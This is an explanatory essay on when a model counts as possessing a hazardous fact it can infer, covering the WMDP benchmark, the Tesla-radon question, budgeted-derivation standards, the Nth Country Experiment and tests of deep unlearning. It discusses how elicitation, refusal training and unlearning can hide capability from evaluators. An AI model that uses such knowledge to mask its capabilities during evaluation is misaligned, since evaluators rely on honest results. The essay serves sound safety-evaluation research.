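# Counting inferred knowledge in dangerous-capability evaluations

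## What the evaluator has to decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence model could help someone cause serious harm. The usual concerns are biological weapons, chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. Most of the models tested are large language models, programs that respond to text with text. An evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, scores its responses, and compares the score with those of human experts or earlier models, or with a threshold the developer set beforehand.

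Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes and specialist organisations run them too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an unreleased OpenAI model on virology problems and reported that it outscored every human expert who had taken the same test.

The developer then has to decide whether to release the model, with what safeguards, and to whom. Anthropic published its results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. The card also gives Anthropic's reasons for releasing the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which capabilities require which precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) records that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with the safeguards meant for "High" capability in cybersecurity. Regulators, auditors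 and customers may later have to judge whether such a decision was sound.

The tests vary widely in cost and realism. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a survey of what developers test, lists several kinds for one company. They include an uplift trial, which measures how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. The company also used long virology tasks and plain knowledge questions.

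A model can sometimes correctly answer a question about a hazardous fact it never learned, because it can infer the fact from others it did learn. The evaluator must then decide whether the model counts as knowing that fact.

### The WMDP benchmark

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public test of hazardous knowledge. They released it because governments and large laboratories kept their own evaluations private, which held back outside research. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

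The team chose the topics by setting out the stages an attacker would have to pass through, and wrote questions for each. In cybersecurity, these stages run from background knowledge and reconnaissance to what an intruder does after breaking in. The largest chemistry category, with 127 questions, is general knowledge of the materials and their properties.

A public test of weapons knowledge would spread hazardous information if its answer key contained real hazardous facts. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about what a person would learn on the way to hazardous knowledge, topics close to it, and components of it. Specialists removed whatever they thought too sensitive, two further experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped the team check the set against United States export controls.

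In the standard procedure, the model writes nothing before it answers. The evaluator's software presents the question and the options, reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. With the same prompt, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 82.2% in biology, 64.7% in chemistry and 55.3% in cybersecurity.

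Li and colleagues cautioned that a model may score highly on questions about the parts and still be unable to combine what it knows into anything dangerous. They also conceded that a model that has memorised key concepts may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands them. Memorisation may affect scores especially in the biology set, because many of its questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Multiple-choice questions also cannot test whether a model would give an attacker the information in a helpful form and in time.

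They checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had withheld from the public set as too sensitive to publish. Two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. This is fair evidence that a model familiar with topics close to a hazardous subject also knows facts central to it. It is little evidence of whether the model can combine those facts, because the private questions were also multiple-choice.

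More than two years later, developers still report WMDP scores, and the scores have risen. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 90.0% in biology, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cybersecurity. xAI nevertheless judged that the model stayed below its safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications) and would give limited practical help to someone already trained. The thresholds are in a separate company framework, and the card's chapter on biology and chemistry does not include them, so a reader of that chapter cannot tell how close the model came to them.

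Another developer has used the set in much the same way. The Future of Life Institute reported in November 2025 that the developer ran the biology and chemistry questions alongside other tests, with an "alert threshold" to give early warning of dangerous capability.

Scores near 90% make it hard to tell a strong model from a stronger one. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer give useful information, although a harder group still separates the models. Epoch AI, a research institute, prefers the Virology Capabilities Test, where expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas.

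GPT-4's 82.2% and Grok 4.6's 90.0% also do not measure quite the same thing, because xAI ran Grok 4.6 at its "high" thinking setting, whereas the 2024 procedure called for an immediate choice of letter. Thinking here means writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes chain of thought as a way for a model to externalise its reasoning, which may let people oversee it. A model that reasons before choosing option C may have remembered the answer or worked it out, and it earns the same mark either way.

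### The radon example

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posed a harmless question with the same structure: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The premises are that the inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The target fact, the piece of information whose possession is in dispute, is that radon is the answer to the question. Getting from the premises to the target fact is a derivation. A question like this can serve as a harmless proxy for a hazardous one because it calls for the same kind of reasoning.

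A model that answers "radon" may have the answer stored. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and a stored fact is one that the model can reproduce from its weights in a context like the one it trained on. Recall is producing a stored fact in answer to a question. For the Tesla question, recall would normally require a training text that already paired the question with its answer. Such texts were presumably rare before 2026, but now that Greenblatt has published the question, training data that includes more recent web pages may well contain one.

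The model may instead have worked the answer out. Biographies give Tesla's age at death and any periodic table gives element 86, so a model that has stored both facts only needs to combine them. It can do this in two short lines of written reasoning. Some models can also answer immediately without writing out any reasoning, and Greenblatt found that recent ones do this with moderate accuracy.

For other models the answer is out of reach, either because they lack a premise or because they have both premises but fail to combine them. Whether an answer is out of reach depends on the budget, which is everything the evaluator allows the model during the test: length of reasoning, number of attempts, tools, further training, and human help. A model that doesn't know Tesla's age can answer once it has a search engine. A small model that immediately replies "uranium" may answer "radon" if it can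 write down the age first. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a fact is out of reach unless it also states the budget.

The result also depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look ignorant, and so can training it to refuse. A wrong answer after poor elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't have given the right one. This is why xAI ran most of its biology and chemistry tests with its production safeguards switched off.

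### Two ways to get it wrong

Counting only stored facts is a strict rule, but it fails with any model that reasons. A model that has stored the periodic table and the ages at which ten thousand people died has the premises for ten thousand questions like the one about Tesla. Hardly any of the answers will have appeared as such in its training text, so the rule would count almost none of them as knowledge, although a user could get any of them by asking. If a hazardous fact were as close to its premises as radon is to Tesla's age, an evaluator following this rule would clear the model, the developer would release it, and a user would get the fact by asking.

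The opposite rule credits the model with everything that follows from the facts it has. Logicians call a set of facts, together with everything that follows from them by stated rules, a deductive closure. The closure can be enormous even when the set of facts is small. The rules of chess fit in a booklet and determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has worked out the answer, even with a computer. An evaluator who counted the whole closure would have to say that any model that can recite the rules of chess already knows the answer.

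In chemistry or biology, the same rule would credit a model that had learned the standard textbooks with discoveries no scientist has made. Almost every capable model would then count as dangerous, and the evaluation could no longer help anyone decide which models to release or where to put safeguards. Wrongly counting a model as dangerous does less harm than clearing a dangerous one, but it still deprives people of a model that would have given an attacker nothing new.

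The evaluator decides when to count a model as possessing a fact, and any workable standard for this has to fall somewhere between these two rules. The competing standards differ in how much derivation they count and what budget they allow for it. An evaluator can't choose among them from a WMDP score, because a high score suggests that the model has many of the premises but doesn't show how far it can get by combining them.

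The choice matters most when a developer has tried to remove hazardous facts from a model. One method is filtering, which means removing hazardous text from the training data. Another is unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen facts while trying to preserve the rest of its knowledge. Li and colleagues designed WMDP partly to test unlearning, and researchers still use it for that. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, measures an unlearning method by the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions. However, Li and colleagues warned that relying on WMDP alone may give a false sense of safety.

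The Tesla question shows one way that could happen. A developer could remove every page that connects Tesla with radon from the training data, but leave in the biographies and the periodic table. A model trained on that data might well get the question wrong if it had to answer immediately, but would probably get it right if it could write two lines first.

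## Choosing a standard for possession

A model that can answer the Tesla question only after writing two lines has the fact by some standards but not others. An evaluator can choose among four standards. The first counts only the facts stored in the weights. The second counts the deductive closure of those facts, meaning everything that follows logically from them. The third counts whatever the model can derive within a stated budget. The fourth counts only what a person gains by using the model.

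Logicians and philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether a person who knows a few things also knows what follows from them. Much of what they worked out applies to models with little change.

### Only stored facts

Greenblatt did much of the reasoning himself when he wrote the Tesla question, because he chose the two facts to combine and his wording specified how to combine them. A defender of the stored-only standard can argue that a model deserves neither credit nor blame for a conclusion the questioner had nearly reached. The standard also fits what developers can control, since they can search the training text for a hazardous passage but not for everything a clever reader might infer from it.

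It is hard to find out what a language model has stored. Expert systems, an older kind of AI program, kept their facts in a database that a programmer could read. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, calls this explicit knowledge and points out that neural networks, including language models, lack it because their weights generally don't correspond one to one with facts or rules. A network may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its outputs fit the rule. If it sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly, its answers may fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so the answers alone don't show whether it uses either. Budding argues that language models can have something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity, which the philosopher Martin Davies called tacit knowledge. This is an internal structure that produces the right answers but can't simply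 be read off.

Budding describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a model's internals so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that a person walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding calls the evidence for tacit knowledge preliminary. If that evidence holds up, a model also uses a stored fact when it answers other questions, and one correct reply is a poor test of whether the model has stored the fact.

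Multiplication shows where the stored-only standard goes wrong. Few people have memorised that 37 × 48 = 1,776, but most can work it out with a pencil, for example by calculating 37 × 50 = 1,850 and subtracting 74. By this standard, a bookkeeper who needs twenty seconds to work it out does not have the answer. But if 1,776 were the combination of a safe and someone had painted "37 × 48" on the door, the safe would not be secure against a burglar who hadn't memorised the product, because he could calculate it.

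Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) provides the terms for this case. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds without thinking about it, as most adults believe that 7 × 8 = 56. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief, which is all most adults have for 37 × 48 = 1,776. A belief that someone already holds can affect what they do before anyone asks about it, as the misplaced Eiffel Tower affected the walking route, whereas a product that nobody has worked out yet affects nothing. But an evaluator of dangerous capabilities worries mainly about a user who does ask, and that user only waits a few seconds longer for an answer that has to be worked out.

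### Everything that follows

The best argument for counting the whole closure is caution. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users will keep finding better prompts and attaching better tools to the model. A test with this year's methods may miss what someone can extract from the same weights next year. The closure doesn't depend on anyone's skill at prompting, so a fact that follows from what the model has stored will still follow next year.

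Applied to the Tesla question, the argument runs like this:

1. The model has the fact that Tesla died at 86.
2. The model has the fact that element 86 is radon.
3. These two facts together entail that radon is the answer to the question.
4. Whoever has some facts has everything that follows from them.
5. Therefore the model has the fact that radon is the answer.

Evaluators can establish the first two claims by asking plain questions, but with some loss: a model that gets each premise right 90% of the time, independently of the other, gets both right only about 81% of the time. An expert has to judge the third claim, because in chemistry and biology premises more often make a conclusion likely than entail it. Most of the dispute is about the fourth claim, the closure principle.

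One test of that principle is a prompt containing a 2,048-bit number (about 617 decimal digits) that is the product of two primes of similar size. The model then has the number, and any capable model has the rules of division. Together these determine the factors, because dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on would eventually leave no remainder. According to the closure principle, the model therefore had the factors as soon as it had the number.

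The smaller factor, however, has about 308 digits. A computer that tried a billion billion divisors every second would need about 10<sup>290</sup> seconds to reach it, and the universe is only about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. Mathematicians have much better methods than trial division, and in 2020 a team used them to factor an 829-bit number, but a 2,048-bit number is far harder. Much of the world's encryption depends on this difficulty. If the model "has" the factors, it has them in a sense that doesn't help an attacker or guide an evaluator.

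The same model could confirm the factors with one multiplication on a calculator if someone showed them to it. It would therefore get full marks on a multiple-choice question that listed the right pair among four options. The evaluator would have done the hard part by supplying the factors, and the score would make the model appear to have a fact it could never have produced.

Under a weaker form of closure, whoever has some facts also has whatever follows from them by an easy step. This principle includes the bookkeeper's sum, but it excludes the factors only if the total number of steps is limited, and such a limit is already a budget. Without a limit, a model that has whatever is one easy step away also has whatever is one easy step beyond that, and so on. Trial division consists entirely of easy steps, so the model would count as having the factors too.

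Philosophers who defend closure for human knowledge usually claim less than the fourth line does. In a careful version, a person who knows one thing, and knows that it implies another, can come to know the second by deducing it from the first while still knowing the first. Until they make the deduction, they may not know the second, and the careful version leaves open how long that may take. The closure argument about models is persuasive because it blurs the difference between "can come to have" and "has".

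### Logical omniscience

Logicians arrived at the unrestricted principle almost by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* treats Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the founding text of the formal study of knowledge. Hintikka represented a person's knowledge as the set of situations that are possible as far as that person can tell. For someone in a windowless room, the set includes situations in which it is raining and others in which it is dry. Stepping outside and seeing rain rules out the dry ones. A person knows a statement when it is true in every situation that remains.

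If statement A implies statement B, then B is true in every situation where A is true, so anyone in such a model who knows A automatically knows B. Jago (2006) notes in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that everyone in the model also knows every truth of logic, however long it is, and whatever their reasoning ability, memory or time to think. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. The model therefore ignores the three limits that an evaluator would want to write into a budget.

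Hintikka knew about the problem in 1962 and defended his rules as describing an idealised kind of knowledge rather than the everyday kind. If someone denies knowing a thing, and an argument they would accept shows that it follows from what they do know, he calls their position "indefensible". His reason is that they would have reached the conclusion alone had they followed the consequences far enough, which in the factoring case would take 10<sup>290</sup> seconds. Jago objects that some statements are too long for any physical being to read, let alone accept an argument for. Hintikka could require only that a proof exist, not that the person would accept it, but then his defence would merely repeat that the conclusion follows, which is no reason to call it knowledge.

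A cleaner solution is to use separate terms for two kinds of belief. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) kept logical omniscience for implicit belief, which covers whatever follows from what an agent believes, and proposed a separate logic for explicit belief, which covers only what the agent actually holds. Levesque also intended the second logic to be easier for a computer to work with. In these terms, the closure argument is a good argument that the model implicitly believes the answer is radon, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone could elicit that answer.

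In a 1975 paper, Hintikka himself moved towards limits by allowing situations that contain a contradiction too subtle for the person to notice. He tied the subtlety to how complicated a statement is. Roughly, understanding a statement that involves picking out at most three objects in succession, such as "every author has some reader who dislikes some critic", commits a person to thinking through sequences of three such choices but no longer ones. Jago argues that this response also fails. Still, unlike the stored-only and closure standards, it makes what a person knows depend on how much reasoning they can fairly be asked to do.

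### What the model can derive within a budget

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that to count as having beliefs, a creature must make some of the sound inferences open to it, but can't be required to make all of them. Which ones it can feasibly make depends on how hard each is for a mind of that kind. An evaluator can't assume that the inferences that are easy for a person are also easy for a language model. A person who knows Tesla's age at death and the periodic table can name the element with that atomic number, radon, just as easily with or without writing the age down first. Many models get it right only if they write the age down first.

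*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* presents several logics for people or machines with limited reasoning. In one of them, an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. This partly answers the complaint that Greenblatt's question did half the reasoning for the model. A question makes the model aware of a combination it might never have considered, so the wording of the question belongs in the budget with everything else the evaluator supplies. If a user would have to think of the combination unaided, a test that names it gives the model more help than the user could.

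Algorithmic knowledge, from the 1994 paper of that name by Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, is the idea that transfers most directly. An agent counts as knowing the facts that its own procedure can establish from the information it has. A language model with fixed weights, a fixed way of choosing each next word and a limit on output length is such a procedure, so evaluators can test whether it establishes a given fact by running it.

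This is the best case for the third standard, which counts what the model can derive within a stated budget. It handles both sums sensibly, since a model can reach 1,776 in a line or two and can't find the factors within any affordable budget. It also treats a user's waiting time as only an inconvenience. Any budget is arbitrary, and a model that needs eleven minutes of reasoning isn't much safer than one that needs ten. But every examination has a time limit, and examiners can defend theirs by pointing to what the candidates will later have to do. I expect a regulator would raise a different objection.

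A developer who is allowed to set the budget might set it low. The standard doesn't prevent this, but it does make the choice public so that others can dispute it.

### Success when the model tries

A budget fixes what the evaluator allows, but it doesn't settle what a success or failure under those conditions is evidence of. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) takes up that question with an imaginary expert, Kevin, who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may have the skill but fail because the light is bad. He may also succeed without the skill, because he has seen these vases before with their labels or because the forgeries in this batch happen to be the battered ones.

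Harding and Sharadin adapt an old account of human abilities, the conditional analysis, which holds that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. They identify the model with its weights and architecture, and count the prompt, the method of choosing words and any output filter as background conditions.

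A model is "trying" to add, in the sense used here, when adding is the best explanation of its output, and this requires no will or intention. Harding and Sharadin give a behavioural test. If a model answers 57 to 23 + 34 because it is trying to add, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. If the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when the number changed, and the evaluator would conclude that the model hadn't been adding. The evaluator discards such outputs, judges the model on the rest, and repeats the exercise under several sets of conditions. The verdict is weaker when fewer outputs remain.

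This standard handles refusals well. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to decline harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfill them, not what it would achieve if it tried. A perfect output filter would also leave the model's general ability intact, although the model and filter together would lack it. Written reasoning, by contrast, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

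The analysis has a well-known problem. In an example that Keith Lehrer published in 1968, a man with a pathological horror of red sweets would take one if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try. The analysis implies that he can take one, which seems wrong. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, share some of the same problems. Harding and Sharadin raise the equivalent case of a model trained so perfectly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. They suggest requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available, and measuring availability by how probable the model makes that action. For an evaluator, much depends on who holds the weights, because outsiders who can retrain the model may be able to undo the refusal with little effort.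 Harding and Sharadin accept that success after a little further training is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

The analysis suits skills better than facts. Harding and Sharadin concede that for very specific capabilities every change to the input may be a relevant one, in which case their test has nothing to hold constant. An evaluator can reword the Tesla question, but replacing Tesla with Darwin changes the fact being tested (Darwin died at 73, so the answer becomes tantalum). Memorisation also matters differently for facts. Kevin's memory of the labels counts against his skill as a judge of vases, but a hazardous fact does the same damage whether a model remembered it or worked it out. The definition asks only for some set of background conditions, however hard they are to bring about. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the computing power needed for retraining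 could measure how hard a capability is to bring out, which is a step towards a budget.

### What a user gains

The fourth standard counts only what a model adds to users' abilities, because people cause the harm. A model adds little by repeating information that a library already offers in plain words, or by producing a correct derivation that no user could follow. An evaluator who uses this standard can ignore the dispute about inference.

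If the standard is uplift, the verdict can change while the model stays the same. When a rival releases a similar system, or an archive puts its old journals online, users gain less from the first model. Users can also gain from a model that lacks the capability itself. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it alone. Measuring uplift is therefore separate from establishing what the model has, and it usually requires trials with people.

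### The Nth Country Experiment

Most real cases fall between the bookkeeper's sum and the 617-digit number. One that didn't involve AI dates from the early 1960s, when American officials feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the following decade. The next year the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California, set out to learn how far a newcomer could get without secrets. It hired David Dobson and Robert Selden, two young physicists with no access to classified information, and asked them to design a "credible" weapon. A third physicist joined a year later.

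The physicists worked from the open literature, with the help of a computer, and only on paper, since the experiment did not include building anything. It ended in April 1967 after about three person-years of work. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, reports that the physicists produced a design described as credible, and that press articles based on interviews with them called the experiment a success. The law treated anything they worked out as secret from the start, or "born classified", so the laboratory had to give them security clearances to cover their own ideas.

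If only stored facts count, Dobson and Selden clearly did not have the design on their first day. Under the closure standard they come closer, but it is still doubtful that they had it, because they hadn't yet read most of what they would use, and many of their premises were in a library. An evaluator would have to decide whether the closure covers only what a person has learned or also what they could look up. The same decision arises for a model with a search engine. An evaluator counting gains would ask how much better off a country would have been with these two than with its own physicists.

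The budget standard gives the most natural answer. They didn't have the design on a budget of one afternoon, but perhaps did on a budget of three person-years, a library and a computer.

Two details in Burr's account support the view that finding the premises is part of the work. When the Energy Department partly declassified the summary report in 1995, it withheld the entire bibliography, although every publication in it was unclassified. Burr infers from the cuts as a whole that the reviewers didn't want to add to anyone's confidence. The physicists also knew from the start that such weapons work, which was very valuable information. General Leslie Groves, who directed the wartime project to build them, called this the big secret in 1945. A test question can help a model in a similar way just by implying that an answer exists.

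Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that censors removed the passages that would show whether the design was any good, so it is unclear how much the experiment proved. In the surviving fragments of the laboratory's own critique, its calculations, made with programs the physicists didn't have, disagreed with two of their figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected result was unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected the design to work as planned. The main evidence in its favour is a compliment that Dobson recalled decades later. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence of success, though he doesn't claim that the design was a failure. He adds that a paper design is very far from being a weapon.

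So "perhaps" is still the right word. The budget standard requires someone to check the product, and the public can't check this one. Even a clear success would have been one attempt by one team, and teams like it might succeed only one time in twenty. Nobody was going to repeat the experiment with new physicists, but an evaluator can repeat a test on a model a hundred times in a morning.

### The working definition

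Those considerations point to a definition with two settings. A model possesses a target fact under budget B at reliability r if it produces the fact in at least a share r of attempts made under B. An attempt is one complete use of the budget. If the budget allows ten tries at the question, all ten count as one attempt, and the evaluator must say in advance how the model or the user picks an answer from them.

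Suppose a model answers "radon" in 40 of 100 immediate replies and in 97 of 100 replies when it writes two lines first. An evaluator who has set r at 0.9 would report that the model doesn't possess the fact under the immediate-answer budget but does under the two-line budget. The two reports are consistent, and a developer who publishes only the first omits the more important result. The observed shares are estimates, so a result close to r needs more attempts.

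Recent research on how models acquire and transfer skills uses similar definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success under a limit on computation. Tasks with a probability near zero count as out of reach, those above a chosen floor count as reliably solvable, and those in between count as uncertain. The floor is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

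Neither definition fully suits hazardous facts. An average over prompts can hide a single prompt that works every time, and an attacker needs only one. The distinction between latent and absent knowledge is also less useful when attackers can train the model further, so the budget should include further training. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern, so an r of 0.9 that suits a product test could be far too high here.

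The definition can still give foolish results if the evaluator chooses the settings carelessly. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random counts as possessing every fact if r is set at 0.25. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that picks each piece of text at random regardless of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, it would produce any given ten-piece answer about once in 10<sup>47</sup> tries, so with a large enough budget it would count as knowing everything ever written. If the budget includes a web page stating the target fact, the evaluation tests little more than whether the model can read. So r has to be well above what guessing achieves, the budget has to reflect the resources a real user could have, and the evaluator has to keep the answer out of what the model receives.

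The other standards are still useful for other questions. A developer who wants to confirm that a filter caught a certain document, or that a model hasn't memorised a classified report, should test what the model has stored. Someone planning ahead can use the closure to anticipate what stronger models might infer and to decide which premises to examine more closely. Gains to users matter most when a company decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The budget standard is for the narrower question of whether a particular model can currently supply a particular fact.

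No laboratory or government institute appears to have published an explicit rule for when an inferred fact counts as possessed, but their test conditions imply one. xAI let Grok 4.6 think before it answered the WMDP questions, and so in effect counted what the model could derive in the thinking it was allowed. The 2024 procedure, which had the model choose a letter immediately, came closer to counting what a model had stored.

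## Listing the premises and the steps to the target

Before testing whether a model possesses a target fact, an evaluator has to state the fact precisely enough to mark an answer right or wrong. It also helps to know how the model might derive the fact, since a failure alone doesn't show where the model went wrong. The evaluator therefore lists the target, each set of premises that would be enough to derive it, and the rule that combines the premises in each set.

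A target should be a statement that an answer either gives or doesn't, such as "element 86 is radon". "The model knows about noble gases" is too vague to mark. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for facts that developers have tried to remove from models, and it excludes questions with more than one right answer. It kept a question about the continent in which a man called Louis Joseph held citizenship, but would have rejected one that asked for "a country associated with this person". The paper also warns that software which compares wording will mark "soccer" wrong if the answer key has "association football". The evaluator should decide in advance which answers count, and should split a procedure into several target facts so that a partly correct answer can get a partial mark.

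Some relations between facts are too loose for listing premises and steps in this way. *GONE* (2026), another test of fact removal, reports strict scores for multi-step questions only on facts from Wikidata, a public database with relations that have a single answer, such as "capital of". It uses its results on ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts with vaguer relations, only as a supplementary check.

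Once the target is settled, the evaluator works backwards from it. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues did this for 1,840 school science questions in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). They turned each question and its answer into one statement, and trained annotators built a tree beneath it, with known facts at the bottom and intermediate conclusions above them. In one step, the conclusion that sodium chloride is a compound follows from the definition of a compound and the fact that sodium chloride consists of two chemically combined elements. A second annotator reviewed every step. The average tree had 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps, and took about 20 minutes to build. A target from specialist research would presumably take far longer.

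The list should also name the rule behind each step, since the rule determines what kind of question will test that step. Qian and colleagues use six forms of rule, which the table illustrates with everyday facts.

| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | Louis Joseph was a citizen of France; France is in Europe | He was a citizen of a European country |
| General rule and a case (modus ponens) | Every mammal has a backbone; a bat is a mammal | A bat has a backbone |
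| Two names for one thing (Leibniz's law) | Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens; Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* | Samuel Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* |
| Combined conditions (conjunctive composition) | Radon is a gas; radon is radioactive | Radon is a radioactive gas |
| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | Australia's capital is Sydney or Canberra; it is not Sydney | Australia's capital is Canberra |
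| Failed consequence (modus tollens) | If whales were fish, they would have gills; they have none | Whales are not fish |

A model's performance can differ greatly between question forms. After one unlearning method, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 63.5% of its accuracy on chain questions but only 27.6% on failed-consequence questions. An evaluator who asked only chain questions would have greatly overestimated how much the method removed. Language models wrote and marked the questions, so part of the gap may come from oddly worded items, but the gap is large enough to justify testing each route in its own form.

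### Facts, rules and minimal sets

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give a formal version of such a list. They wanted to know whether removing a fact from a model also stops people from deducing it from the facts that remain.

They write each fact as a triplet of an object, a relation and another object. The triplet (Camila, husband, Xavier) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. A set of triplets is a knowledge base, K. A rule states which facts together yield another fact, as in this one:

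(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is also Z, then Y is X's child. To find the deductive closure of K under a set of rules R, one applies the rules to the facts in K, adds the results to K, and repeats until nothing new appears. Wu and colleagues write the closure as Ω(K, R) and use it to trace which facts depend on which, so the philosophical objections to treating a whole closure as knowledge don't apply to their use of it.

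Suppose an unlearning method removes a set of facts U, leaving K − U. The method has "deeply unlearned" the target if the rules can't derive it from the remaining facts, that is, if the target is not in Ω(K − U, R). A set of facts is a minimal deep unlearning set if removing all of them blocks the target but keeping any one of them lets the rules derive it again. One target can have many such sets.

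Two measures, a recall score and an accuracy score, use these sets. Wu and colleagues call the first one "recall", in the statistical sense, but "recall score" is clearer here because "recall" could also mean a model retrieving a stored fact.

- Recall score: the share of a minimal set that the method removed. If there are several minimal sets, the one with the highest share counts.
- Accuracy score: the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still has.

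Their family example has three facts:

- A: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- B: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Target: Camila's child is Wyatt.

If the knowledge base contains only these facts, the target follows from A and B by the rule above. Removing only the target therefore achieves little, because anyone who gets A and B from the model can deduce it. To block the target, a method must also remove either A or B, so the two minimal sets to remove are the target with A and the target with B.

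| Facts the method removes | Recall score | Accuracy score | Does the target still follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Target and A | 1 | 1 | No |
| Target, A and B | 1 | 0 | No |

At any recall score below 1, such as 1/2, the target is as easy to deduce as it was before, because every removal that blocks the target includes at least one complete minimal set. An evaluator should therefore read the recall score as a pass or a fail. Finding the best minimal set in a large knowledge base can take an impractical amount of computing, so Wu and colleagues generated many sets at random and used the best of those. A measured score can therefore be somewhat lower than the true one.

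### The family experiment

Wu and colleagues found real databases too incomplete for their purpose. Some entries listed one country as another's neighbour but left out the reverse. So they invented a four-generation family network of 100 people, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They also wrote 48 rules, such as the one about husbands and fathers.

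The researchers trained four language models until each had memorised the facts, then picked 55 family facts and tried to remove them one at a time, using four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the target fact. Negative preference optimisation also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model changes from its original state. The other two methods first overtrain a copy of the model on the target. One then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights, while the other steers the model's choice of words away from what the copy would write.

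No method averaged 0.8 or more on both scores. Methods either left the target deducible or lost more than 20% of the facts that should have stayed. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77% of the other facts when its recall score was at least 0.8, and even that recall score doesn't guarantee that the target can't be deduced. Removing the target itself, without also preventing its deduction, was easy by comparison, and gradient ascent did it with little other damage.

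Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts. Wu and colleagues call all these facts irrelevant, but they include facts about the target's close relatives, and a method aimed at one relationship perhaps unsurprisingly disturbs others.

These results come from old, small models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the four methods worked better on the larger ones, so current systems may not show exactly the same losses. However, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

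The experiment also didn't test whether a model would deduce the target itself, which an evaluator needs to know. Wu and colleagues asked the models for individual facts and applied the rules themselves. They showed that a person who extracted the remaining facts could often deduce the target.

### Testing premises and routes

Wu and colleagues looked for the facts they would have to remove from the model to block the target. An evaluator can use the same kind of list to find which facts the model already lacks, without removing any.

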